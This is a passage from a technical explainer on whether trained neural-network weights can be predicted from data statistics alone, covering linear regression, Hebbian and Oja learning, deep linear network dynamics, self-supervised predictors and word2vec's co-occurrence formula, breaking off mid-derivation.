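# When trained weights can be predicted from data statistics alone

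## What it means to predict weights from data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one neuron, or unit of the network, affects another. To train a network, developers start with random weights, run examples through it, and let an algorithm adjust the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Researchers usually find out which weights result by running the training. In some cases, however, they can calculate the weights, or important properties of them, before any training, from data statistics alone. These are simple averages over the training data, such as how strongly two input variables rise and fall together or how often two words occur near each other. These cases include linear models small enough to solve on paper, word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), and, for the early part of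 training, transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### Training as a procedure

Training reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error. When the network predicts a number, the loss is usually the squared difference between prediction and target, averaged over the examples. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, computes a new gradient, and repeats. The multiplier is called the learning rate. Most training runs compute each gradient on a small batch of examples, so the order of the data somewhat affects the result. Theorists often simplify by using all the data at every step and making the steps so small that the weights move along a smooth curve.

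Initialization and weight decay also matter. Initialization means the random starting values of the weights, including their overall size. Weight decay is a term in the update that steadily shrinks every weight towards zero, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it away from zero.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanics of learning modeled on physics. They list the ingredients as architecture, data, task and learning rule, and point out that all of them are explicit and measurable. They see complexity, rather than opacity, as the obstacle to a theory. The weights are therefore always predictable in a trivial sense, by doing the training itself. The same data in the same order, the same starting weights and the same settings produce the same weights, apart from rounding errors in the hardware.

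The question is whether one can calculate the trained weights from only a short summary of the data. Statisticians call a summary "sufficient" when it retains everything in the data that bears on the answer. Simon and colleagues list as open problems which minimal statistics would suffice for natural data and whether they differ between models and stages of training.

### An example with two inputs

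The smallest case that shows the difficulty has two input variables and one target. Suppose that all three average zero. The covariance of two such variables is the average of their product: positive if they tend to rise and fall together, zero if they have no linear relation. The covariance matrix is the table of these averages for every pair of inputs, with each input's own variance on the diagonal. The input-output correlation is the average product of each input with the target, one number per input. (It is a looser use of "correlation" than the one in statistics textbooks, where the number has to lie between −1 and 1.)

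Let the covariance matrix Σ and the input-output correlation c be

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The model predicts the target as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the loss is half the average squared error. Multiplying out the square gives

$$L(w) = \tfrac12\,\overline{y^2} - c^\top w + \tfrac12\, w^\top \Sigma\, w ,$$

where the first term is half the average squared target and does not depend on the weights. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η is then

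$$w \;\leftarrow\; w + \eta\,(c - \Sigma w).$$

The individual examples have dropped out. There could be four of them or four billion; only Σ and c enter the update.

Start from zero. The term Σw vanishes, and the first step points along c, that is, along (1, 0.5). Each input receives weight in proportion to its own correlation with the target. With a learning rate of 0.1 the weights are now (0.1, 0.05). At the second step the correction Σw is (0.125, 0.1), the weights move to (0.1875, 0.09), and the balance has already begun to tilt towards the first input. Training stops when c = Σw, and the solution of that equation is

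$$w = \Sigma^{-1}c = (1,\,0).$$

The second input ends with a weight of zero. It correlated with the target only because it correlated with the first input, so it has nothing left to explain once the first input has its full weight. If the training steps are very small, the second weight rises to about 0.19 before falling back to zero.

(1, 0.5) and (1, 0) are different functions of the same data statistics, and each correctly describes the weights at some point in training. Reading the weights directly off the correlations gives their correct direction early in training, but not their final values.

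With weight decay, each step also subtracts ηλw, so the weights settle where c − Σw = λw. For λ = 0.5 that gives (0.625, 0.125). As λ grows, the weights shrink and their direction moves back towards (1, 0.5), so with strong enough decay the correlations alone nearly predict the direction of the final weights.

Whether Σ and c are enough to predict the trained weights depends on the model as well as the data. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, and the target is $x_1$ in one dataset and $x_1 + x_1x_2 - 0.5$ in another. The extra part, $x_1x_2 - 0.5$, has mean zero and is uncorrelated with each input, so Σ and c are identical and gradient descent on a linear model follows the same path on both datasets. But the average of $x_1x_2y$ is 0 in the first dataset and 1.25 in the second. This difference affects the training of a network that can represent products of inputs, so Σ and c are not enough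 to predict its weights.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, wrote out gradient descent for a linear network with one hidden layer, a row of neurons between input and output. They found that the data still affect learning only through the input correlations and the input-output correlations, as they do without the hidden layer. But the update to each layer now contains the other layer's weights, so the course of learning depends on the initial weights. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) adds that this dependence fades when learning starts from small weights, so that the two sets of correlations alone determine its course.

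### What there is to predict

"Predicting the weights" can mean several things, the hardest of which is predicting every individual weight. Simon and colleagues regard a theory that tracks single parameters in practical systems as "all but hopeless" because there are so many parameters, interacting in so many ways. Predicting every weight also faces an obstacle in principle, even with only two hidden neurons.

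Take a network with two inputs in which the first hidden neuron has incoming weights (3, 1) and outgoing weight 5, and the second has incoming weights (0, 2) and outgoing weight −1. The output is the sum of the two neurons' contributions. Now swap the neurons, incoming and outgoing weights together. The sum has the same two terms in the other order, so the function is unchanged for every possible input, yet the list of weights is different:

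$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general form of this permutation symmetry for a hidden layer of any width. Ten different neurons can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. The random starting weights determine the ordering, because data statistics contain no information about which neuron comes first.

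The problem does not arise in some settings. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses corpus statistics to approximate whole weight matrices of a transformer early in training, when training starts from very small weights. In its simplified architecture, the rows and columns of each matrix correspond to words in the vocabulary, which, unlike hidden neurons, have fixed identities.

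Otherwise the natural retreat is to the weight Gram matrix, the weight matrix multiplied by its own transpose. For both versions of the little network above it is

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

because the product adds up the neurons' contributions and the order of a sum does not matter. What survives is how strongly the layer amplifies each direction in the space of inputs. The Gram matrix still holds more than the function does, though. If the neurons use the common ReLU rule (pass positive values on, set negative ones to zero), one can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight without changing any output, and the Gram matrix does change.

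A theory may also predict only the leading directions, the ones the layer amplifies most. In the example, one direction, roughly (0.88, 0.47), accounts for about three quarters of the total. An approximate theory can predict this direction accurately even if it is far off on the rest, and that would be enough for many purposes.

The next target is the geometry of representations, meaning how far apart the network's internal responses to different inputs lie and what shape they form. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derived from pairwise word statistics that the twelve months should form a circle and historical years a curved line, and found matching shapes in word embeddings and large language models. A result like this does not determine which neurons represent the circle.

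The next target below geometry is the learned function, which is the network's output for every input, whatever weights produce it. Kernel methods, which predict from similarity scores between inputs, address this target. The last target is the test error, the average error on examples outside the training set. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) predicted how this error falls as the number of training images grows, using the images' covariance matrix and a breakdown of the target function into polynomials. Test error is a single number for each dataset size, so it contains less detail than a matrix of weights, and two models with the same test error can err on entirely different inputs.

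These levels are only roughly ordered by difficulty. Networks with different internal geometry can compute the same function, and knowing the geometry is not enough to predict how later layers will use it. Still, success at one level is easy to mistake for success at a harder one. A good forecast of test error, for example, is not evidence that the weights can be predicted.

### Formulas before training and relations after it

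Results also differ in when they become usable. The formula $\Sigma^{-1}c$ gives the weights before training begins, because it requires only measured statistics of the data. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives such a formula for a close approximation of word2vec, a method that learns word embeddings from which words occur near each other. The formula contains only corpus statistics and training settings. It determines the embeddings up to a rotation of the whole set, so it predicts their Gram matrix, the table of inner products between word embeddings, but not their individual coordinates.

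Other results hold for a trained network but can't be evaluated without it. For example, when training with weight decay reaches stationarity, where the average update is zero, the push from the data must exactly balance the shrinkage from the decay. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, write this balance as an equality between the average learning signal and the decay strength times the weights. The equality holds for almost any learning rule, but the learning signal depends on the trained network's errors, which can't be computed before the network is trained.

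The two-input example had this kind of balance, c − Σw = λw. The unknown weights appear linearly on both sides, so a line of algebra gives a formula for them. In a deep nonlinear network, the left side depends on the weights through the prediction on every example, and there is no known general method for isolating them.

The neural feature ansatz, a conjecture from *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), is another relation of this sort. It links a layer's weight Gram matrix to the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix that shows which input directions most change the network's output, averaged over the data. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) states the ansatz for the first layer as proportionality between the Gram matrix and some power of the AGOP. Computing the AGOP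 requires the trained network's gradients.

The output of the two-input model changes with its inputs at rates $w_1$ and $w_2$, so its AGOP is the Gram matrix of its weights. The ansatz therefore holds exactly for any weights, including the untrained weights (7, −3), and gives no information about which weights training will produce. In deeper networks the relation is far from automatic. Simon and colleagues report that it is inexact but often gives the top directions of the first-layer Gram matrix very accurately. This tells us something about trained networks, but we can use it to predict them only if we can work out the gradients without training.

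### Three accounts

Results like these have led to three accounts of what gradient descent learns. The correlation account treats trained weights as a record of which things varied or occurred together in the data. The kernel account predicts the trained function rather than the weights, using a fixed kernel, the function that supplies the similarity scores. The self-consistency account treats the weights as the solution to a condition that involves the trained network itself, such as the balance under weight decay.

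They differ on how much the starting weights matter. In the two-input example, the starting weights don't affect the final weights, but adding a hidden layer is enough to change that. They also differ on how much of what networks learn lies in higher-order statistics, which involve three or more variables or words at a time, like the triple product that the linear model could not use. It is an open question whether any of the three would let a developer predict a model's dispositions before training it. Dispositions are stable tendencies, such as a preference, a persona or a way of generalizing.

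## The correlation account: Hebbian learning and linear networks

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when both are active together. The Hebbian update applies this idea to artificial neurons by changing each weight in proportion to the product of its input and output activities. Over training, each weight accumulates the sum of these products. If gradient descent does something similar, we should be able to predict trained weights from the correlations in the data. This is nearly right for linear networks, and the missing part can be calculated exactly.

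### Hebb's rule and its runaway growth

Take one neuron with inputs x, weights w and output $y = w^\top x$. A Hebbian step with learning rate η is

$$\Delta w = \eta\, y\, x = \eta\, x x^\top w .$$

If the weights change slowly compared with the flow of examples, we can average over the data while treating w as fixed. For inputs with mean zero, the average of $xx^\top$ is the covariance matrix Σ, so the average step is

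$$\overline{\Delta w} = \eta\, \Sigma w .$$

On average, Hebb's rule multiplies the weight vector by the covariance matrix and adds a small fraction of the result to the weights, without using a target or an error.

The covariance matrix from the two-input example, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, has two eigenmodes. One is (1, 1), the direction in which both inputs rise together, with strength 1.5. The other is (1, −1), the direction in which one input rises as the other falls, with strength 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the part of w along (1, 1) by 1.15 and the part along (1, −1) by 1.05. If the weights start at (1, 0), which contains equal amounts of both, then after 50 steps the first part has grown about 1,084-fold and the second about 11-fold. The weights are then roughly (548, 536), which is close to the direction (1, 1), and they keep growing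 exponentially.

Nothing in the plain Hebbian rule stops the weights from growing. Lecture slides from MIT show that, in the limit of small steps, the squared length of w grows at a rate proportional to $y^2$, which is never negative. Larger weights produce larger outputs, which produce larger updates. We can therefore predict the direction of w but not its final value, because w never settles.

### Oja's and Sanger's rules

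Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, started from a version of the rule that rescales the weights to length one after every step. When η is small, a Hebbian step changes the squared length from 1 to about $1 + 2\eta y^2$, so dividing by the length is nearly the same as multiplying by $1 - \eta y^2$. Multiplying out and dropping terms in $\eta^2$ gives Oja's rule:

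$$\Delta w = \eta\, y\,(x - y\,w).$$

The first term is Hebb's. The second shrinks the weights, and the shrinkage increases with the square of the output, so the length stays close to one without any explicit rescaling. The average step is

$$\overline{\Delta w} = \eta\,\big(\Sigma w - (w^\top \Sigma w)\, w\big).$$

This is zero when Σw is a multiple of w and w has length one, which holds for every eigenmode of Σ. Only the strongest one is stable. Oja proved this by showing that the ratio of the weight along a weaker eigenmode to the weight along the strongest shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between their strengths. In the example, the gap is 1 and the weights settle at (0.71, 0.71). Statisticians call this direction, along which the data vary most, the top principal component.

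The theorem requires one eigenmode to be stronger than all the others and the starting weights to have some component along it. For the noisy, example-by-example version, the learning rate must also fall gradually towards zero. Under these conditions, the covariance matrix is enough to predict this neuron's weights, apart from their overall sign. The starting weights affect only that sign. For example, a neuron that starts at (−1, 0) ends at (−0.71, −0.71).

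With several output neurons, Oja's rule applied to each separately would send them all to the same component. Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, avoided this by giving the neurons an order. Neuron i follows

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, y_i\Big(x - \sum_{k=1}^{i} y_k w_k\Big).$$

The first neuron follows Oja's rule. The rule subtracts the first neuron's contribution from the input to the second, so the strongest remaining direction is the second principal component. Each later neuron likewise learns from what remains after the contributions of all earlier neurons are subtracted. Sanger proved by induction that, from random starting weights, M neurons converge with probability one to the first M principal components in order. This ordering also removes the permutation problem, since neuron 3 always learns component 3.

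Sanger wanted a practical way to find principal components. With 4,000 inputs, the correlation matrix has 16 million entries, but a network with 16 outputs needs to compute only 64,000 input-output products at each step. The trained weights can be predicted from the covariance matrix because Sanger designed the learning rule to extract that matrix's principal components. Gradient descent wasn't designed for that purpose, so we need a separate argument to establish whether it does anything comparable.

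### Error times input

Consider a layer with weight matrix W, outputs y = Wx and targets t. For the squared error, the gradient update and the Hebbian update are

$$\Delta W_{\text{gradient}} = \eta\,(t-y)\,x^\top, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{Hebb}} = \eta\, y\, x^\top .$$

Each is a product of something at the output end and the activity at the input end. They share the input factor. At the output end, gradient descent uses the error and Hebb's rule uses the output. Averaged over the data, with C for the input-output correlation (a matrix now, with one row per output), they become

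$$\overline{\Delta W}_{\text{gradient}} = \eta\,(C - W\Sigma), \qquad \overline{\Delta W}_{\text{Hebb}} = \eta\, W\Sigma .$$

The gradient update is the same as in the two-input example, and it contains the Hebbian update with a minus sign. The other term, C, is the update Hebb's rule would produce with the output neurons held at their target values.

A hidden layer has no targets of its own. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in deep networks, gives each hidden neuron an error signal that depends on the network's targets and on the weights of all later layers. Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, stress that a Hebbian rule needs only the activities at the two ends of a connection, while backpropagation needs an error computed later and elsewhere in the network. Two hidden neurons with identical activity get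 identical Hebbian updates, but their gradient updates can point in opposite directions if their outgoing weights have opposite signs. Although weight decay can make gradient updates look Hebbian late in training, a hidden layer's own activities do not in general determine how gradient descent will change its weights.

Journé and colleagues also provide a measure of how far a network can get without the error signal. Their rule, SoftHebb, is

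$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\, y_k\,(x_i - u_k w_{ik}),$$

where $u_k$ is neuron k's total weighted input and $y_k$ its activity after competition with the other neurons in the layer. If $y_k$ equalled $u_k$, this would be Oja's rule. They trained each layer this way and then fitted a final classifier to the labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a single hidden layer reached 43.9%, against 55.7% with backpropagation. A four-layer network designed for images reached 80.3%, against 84.0%. That is surprisingly close. But the same comparison lists 99.4% for a backpropagation-trained network with 152 layers, and SoftHebb reached only 27.3% on ImageNet, a much larger and harder set of photographs. Nor is the 80.3% all due to pairwise correlations, because the competition between neurons is nonlinear and makes the updates depend on more than Σ.

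### The one minimum of a linear network

A linear network has no nonlinear step between its layers, so its weight matrices multiply out to a single matrix. Adding layers doesn't let it compute anything new, but does change how it learns. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, studied a linear network with two weight matrices, $W_1$ into the hidden layer and $W_2$ out of it, and fewer hidden neurons than inputs or outputs. They showed that every minimum of the network's loss gives the same overall function $W_2W_1$. One can calculate this function from Σ and C by taking the ordinary least-squares solution $C\Sigma^{-1}$ and keeping only the part of its predictions that lies along their strongest principal components, one per hidden neuron.

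Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle, meaning that the loss still falls in some direction. Most saddles correspond to keeping the wrong components. With ten outputs and three hidden neurons, there are 120 ways to choose three components. One gives the minimum and the other 119 give saddles. The remaining saddles use fewer than three components.

The closest link to Hebbian learning comes when the targets are the inputs themselves, so that the network has to reproduce its input through a narrow hidden layer. Such a network is called an autoencoder. At the minimum, it projects the input onto its top principal components. For the two-input example and one hidden neuron the overall function is

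$$W_2W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the hidden neuron's incoming weights lie along (1, 1), exactly where Oja's rule puts them. Baldi and Hornik noted the match themselves. Gradient descent on the reconstruction error and a Hebbian rule with no error signal at all are looking for the same direction, which is about as good as the evidence for the correlation account gets.

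With several hidden neurons, each neuron's weights can mix several principal components instead of matching a single one, because replacing $W_1$ by $GW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2G^{-1}$ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible matrix $G$. Baldi and Hornik expected training to produce a rather random-looking mixture, and thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the connection to principal components. The data statistics determine the function and the set of directions the hidden layer uses, but not how those directions are divided among its neurons.

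The result carries over to deeper linear networks. *Linear Learning* (Baldi) argued that the narrowest layer then plays the role of the hidden layer, and *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi) proved that every local minimum is global for any depth and any widths. Deeper networks have worse saddle points, where the curvature of the loss doesn't reveal a way down. These results don't determine how long training takes or what the network has learned if training stops early.

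### One mode at a time

Saxe and colleagues solved for the weights throughout training as well as at the end, under two assumptions. One is that the inputs are whitened, which means preprocessing has equalized their variances and removed their correlations, so Σ is the identity matrix. C then contains all the relevant information about the data. A singular value decomposition splits C into modes, each of which pairs an input pattern with an output pattern and has a strength s. In a dataset of living things, for example, one mode might pair the inputs that separate plants from animals with the features on which plants and animals differ.

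The other assumption concerns the starting weights. They must be aligned, so that each input pattern already connects to its own output pattern through its own direction in the hidden layer, with no connections across modes. If that is true at the start, it stays true, and the modes evolve independently. Let a be the weight of one mode into the hidden layer and b its weight out. Then

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab),$$

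where τ is the learning time constant, the inverse of the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other. When both are tiny, neither grows much, and this is why deep linear networks can sit on a long plateau before anything seems to happen.

If a and b start equal, their product u = ab, which is the strength with which the network reproduces the mode, follows

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0},$$

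with $u_0$ for the starting value. This is an S-shaped curve from $u_0$ up to s. Setting u to s/2 gives the time at which the mode is half-learned:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the data contain two modes, with strengths 3 and 1, and both start at 0.001. The stronger is half-learned at ln(2999)/6 = 1.33 and the weaker at ln(999)/2 = 3.45, in units of τ. The full curves are:

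| Time (units of τ) | Mode with s = 3 | Mode with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 2.946 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 3.000 | 0.288 |
| 4 | 3.000 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 3.000 | 0.957 |

At time 2 the network has learned 98% of the stronger mode and 5% of the weaker one. If training stopped there, the network would, for practical purposes, have learned only one of the two associations, although both are in C from the beginning. A starting value a thousand times smaller would increase the half-times to 2.49 and 6.91 but would not change the order in which the modes are learned or their final values.

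The hidden layer is what produces this separation. For L weight matrices that start with equal strengths, Saxe and colleagues derive

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = L\,u^{2-2/L}\,(s-u).$$

For L = 2 this is the equation above. For L = 1 the power of u disappears, leaving $\tau\,du/dt = s-u$. Every mode closes the same fraction of its remaining gap per unit of time, and starting from zero, both would be half-learned at time 0.69. A model without a hidden layer, given the same whitened data, therefore learns all its associations in parallel. Adding a second matrix makes the model learn the strong ones first, because a mode's growth now depends on how large it already is.

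Real networks start from random weights, which are not aligned with anything in the data. Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters on an artificial dataset of 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree, so that some features separate large groups of items and others small ones. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely, with some delay because the modes at first compete for the same hidden neurons. A network whose hidden neurons apply the tanh function, which flattens for large inputs, also behaved much as predicted, but Saxe and colleagues thought this result probably depended on the problem. A tanh network with small starting weights is approximately linear, so the formula should work early in training, but they did not expect it to stay accurate once the neurons leave the approximately linear range.

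The whitening assumption can be relaxed too. The modes still separate if the input patterns that matter for the task match the principal components of the inputs. In that case, a mode whose input pattern has variance v ends at s/v. Saxe and colleagues found that this match approximately holds for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When the patterns and components differ, the modes interact and the simple curves no longer apply.

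More than a decade later, Simon and colleagues still treat this as the canonical result on deep linear networks. Across many later analyses, they find that networks tend to learn some components of a task before others, and that this tendency gets stronger with smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier gradients and weight decay. Similarly, nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones. This similarity supports using the linear theory as a guide to what to expect, but it isn't enough to calculate a number like 1.33 for a nonlinear network.

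### What training leaves unchanged

Saxe and colleagues also noticed that $a^2 - b^2$ never changes during training. The same holds for whole weight matrices, and for data of any kind, whitened or not. Write $E = C - W_2W_1\Sigma$ for the average product of the errors and the inputs. The gradient equations are

$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top E, \qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt} = E\,W_1^\top .$$

From these, both $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ change at the rate $(W_2^\top E W_1^\top + W_1E^\top W_2)/\tau$. Their difference therefore stays constant:

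$$W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top = \text{constant}.$$

Both matrices have one row and one column per hidden neuron. The first is the second layer's weight Gram matrix, and the other is the corresponding product for the first layer, taken on its output side.

For example, suppose a single mode has strength 3. If a and b start equal, they both end at 1.73, the square root of 3. If they start at 2 and 0.5, the difference of their squares stays at 3.75, so they end at about 2.33 and 1.29. The product is 3 either way, so the trained function is the same, but the split between the layers depends on their starting values.

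When the starting weights are very small, the constant is close to zero, and the law becomes much more useful for prediction. Let M = $W_2W_1$ be the network's overall function. If $W_1W_1^\top = W_2^\top W_2$, then

$$(W_1^\top W_1)^2 = W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2 W_1 = M^\top M,$$

and the first layer's weight Gram matrix is the matrix square root of $M^\top M$. With enough hidden neurons, training ends at $M = C\Sigma^{-1}$, so this is a closed form in Σ and C. For whitened data, the eigenmodes of this Gram matrix have the same strengths as the modes of C, 3 and 1 in the example. The layer itself amplifies the two input directions by the square roots of these numbers, 1.73 and 1. All that remains unknown is a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer, where Baldi and Hornik's result had allowed any invertible mixture. Here the correlation account really does predict weights, in the sense of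 a Gram matrix, from data statistics alone.

The derivation assumes linear hidden neurons and steps small enough to treat training as a smooth curve. Small starting weights are less essential, because weight decay of strength λ on both layers makes the difference between the two products shrink exponentially, so the layers approach balance from any start. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, proved a version of this for networks that learn without labels, then used the theory in networks of practical size.

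### Setting a layer from its correlations

If correlations determine a layer's weights, it should be possible to compute them without training. Wu, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Layer-wise Networks Have Closed-Form Weights*, do this for every layer of a classifier, starting from the bottom. Each layer has one weight vector per class, which is the sum of the layer's inputs over all training examples of that class, up to a scale factor. With labels coded as one for the correct class and zero for the others, the first layer's weights are therefore the input-output correlation multiplied by a constant. The layer's outputs then pass through a nonlinear step based on a Gaussian similarity function, and the next layer's weights are computed from the results in the same way.

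Wu and colleagues proved that, with a suitable width for the Gaussian at each layer, adding layers brings the network arbitrarily close to the best possible value of its objective, provided that no two identical examples have different labels. In the limit, two examples have similarity 1 if they share a class and 0 otherwise. The theorem is about separating the training examples, which a lookup table could also do. It does not imply that gradient descent would find the same weights. From the second layer on, the sums run over nonlinear functions of the inputs, so they contain higher-order statistics as well as pairwise ones.

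Tian and colleagues studied a case closer to ordinary practice, self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by producing matching representations for two altered versions of the same picture, such as cropped or recoloured ones. A network can achieve this trivially by giving every picture the same representation, which is called collapse. Many methods prevent collapse by also pushing the representations of different pictures apart. BYOL and SimSiam instead add a module called a predictor to one of the two branches and block the gradient through the other. It was unclear why this prevents collapse, and Tian and colleagues analysed it using a linear model of the kind in this section. They found that training tends to align the eigenmodes of a linear predictor with those of the correlation matrix of its inputs.

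Their next method, DirectPred, computes the predictor's weights instead of training them. It keeps a running estimate F of the correlation matrix of the predictor's inputs and gives the predictor the same eigenvectors as F. Each of the predictor's eigenvalues is the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue of F, plus a small constant. Gradient descent still trains the rest of the network.

They tested the finished representations by fitting a simple classifier to them. On CIFAR-10, DirectPred reached 85.2% accuracy in the shortest training runs and 89.5% in the longest. On STL-10, which has somewhat larger photographs, it reached 77.9% and 78.9%. A hybrid that applied the formula at every fifth batch and used gradient updates in between reached 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and 80.3% on STL-10 in the longest runs. On ImageNet, DirectPred beat a linear predictor trained by gradient descent by 5 percentage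 points after 60 passes through the data and by 2.5 points after 300. DirectPred did about as well as more complicated nonlinear predictors.

These are good results for a layer that never received a gradient update. They are weaker evidence that the formula gives the weights gradient descent would have found, because a rather different formula also works. *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision* (2021) introduced DirectCopy, which skips the square root and the eigenmode calculation and uses F itself, with a small added term, as the predictor. The paper reports substantially better accuracy than DirectPred, especially in longer training, so the eigenmodes seem to matter more than their exact strengths. Tian and colleagues also tried the predictor that was optimal for the network's current representations, but it failed, so the best predictor for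 the current step is a poor choice for the whole run.

F is also not a data statistic, because it is an average over the outputs of a network still in training. DirectPred has to keep re-estimating it because the layers below the predictor keep changing. Calculating the predictor's weights before training would require predicting those layers first, and they are nonlinear and still trained by gradient descent.

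## Word embeddings calculated from co-occurrence counts

word2vec has no lower layers that one would have to predict first. Its inputs are words, its weights are the word embeddings themselves, and its loss depends on the text only through how often each word and each pair of words occurs. It is the clearest case on real data in which a formula gives a close approximation of trained weights, up to a rotation, before anyone trains the network.

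### The task and its loss

word2vec goes through a text and pairs each word with its neighbours, for example the five words on either side. For each of these genuine pairs it also makes k fake ones, keeping the first word and drawing the second at random from the vocabulary. The model has to tell the genuine pairs from the fakes. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced this method, called negative sampling, as a cheap substitute for computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every step.

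Each word has two vectors, one for when it comes first in a pair and one for when it is the neighbour. A pair's score $x$ is the inner product of the first word's vector and the neighbour's vector for those roles, and the model's probability that the pair is genuine is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Gradient descent raises the scores of genuine pairs and lowers those of fake pairs.

The trained vectors capture a good deal of meaning, although the task doesn't refer to it. For example, the vector for "Madrid" minus the vector for "Spain" plus the vector for "France" is closer to the vector for "Paris" than to any other word's vector. A model that Mikolov and colleagues trained on a billion words of news correctly completed 61% of a large set of such analogies.

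To see what the vectors depend on, let $P_{ij}$ be the share of genuine pairs that consist of words i and j, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be the words' own frequencies. If words were scattered at random, the pair's share would be $P_iP_j$, and this is also how often the pair turns up among the fakes. The part of the average loss that involves this pair's score is

$$\ell_{ij}(x) = P_{ij}\,\log(1+e^{-x}) + k\,P_iP_j\,\log(1+e^{x}).$$

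The order of the words in the text, the sentences they came from and everything else about the corpus have dropped out. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{x} = P_{ij}/(kP_iP_j)$, or

$$x = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} - \log k .$$

Levy and Goldberg derived this result in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which computational linguists were already using to measure association. PMI is zero when two words co-occur as often as they would by chance, positive when they co-occur more often, and negative when they co-occur less often. Two words that co-occur three times as often as chance have a PMI of log 3, or about 1.10.

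### Too few dimensions

The derivation assumes that each word pair's score can take its best value independently of the others, which requires very long vectors. Levy and Goldberg trained on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which gives about 36 billion scores, while two sets of vectors with 1,000 dimensions contain fewer than 0.4 billion numbers. The model therefore has to compress the PMI table, and the formula doesn't determine how. The formula also gives minus infinity for every pair that never occurs in the corpus, which is most pairs.

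Levy and Goldberg compared word2vec's vectors with those from a singular value decomposition, which directly computes the best compression of a table in the least-squares sense. They used a version of the table with negative values replaced by zero. The decomposition's vectors were slightly better than word2vec's at ranking pairs of words by similarity, but much worse at grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", where their best score was 45%, against 63% for word2vec. Levy and Goldberg suspected that weighting caused the difference. The word2vec loss gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs than to errors on rare ones, while the decomposition treats all pairs alike.

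The uncompressed table, with negative values replaced by zero, came within a millionth of the best possible loss but scored only 47% on the same analogies, so getting close to the minimum loss was not enough either. The success of word2vec's vectors on analogies evidently has to do with the compression.

### A loss with an exact solution

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics*, Karkada and colleagues approximated the loss first, then solved the approximation exactly with the limit on the number of dimensions in place. The earlier approach was to solve the exact loss without that limit and then compress the solution.

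They first gave each word a single vector, so that the score of a pair is $x = w_i\cdot w_j$. Then they replaced the logarithms by the first terms of their Taylor series around zero:

$$\log(1+e^{\pm x}) \approx \log 2 \pm \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x^2}{8}.$$

The approximation is good for moderate scores. At x = 1 it gives 1.318 for the function with the plus sign, where the true value is 1.313. Because x is itself a product of weights, the approximate loss is quartic, meaning fourth-order, in the weights. With one fake per genuine pair, and apart from a constant, the loss of a pair becomes

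$$\frac{P_{ij}+P_iP_j}{8}\,\big(w_i\cdot w_j - M_{ij}\big)^2, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} .$$

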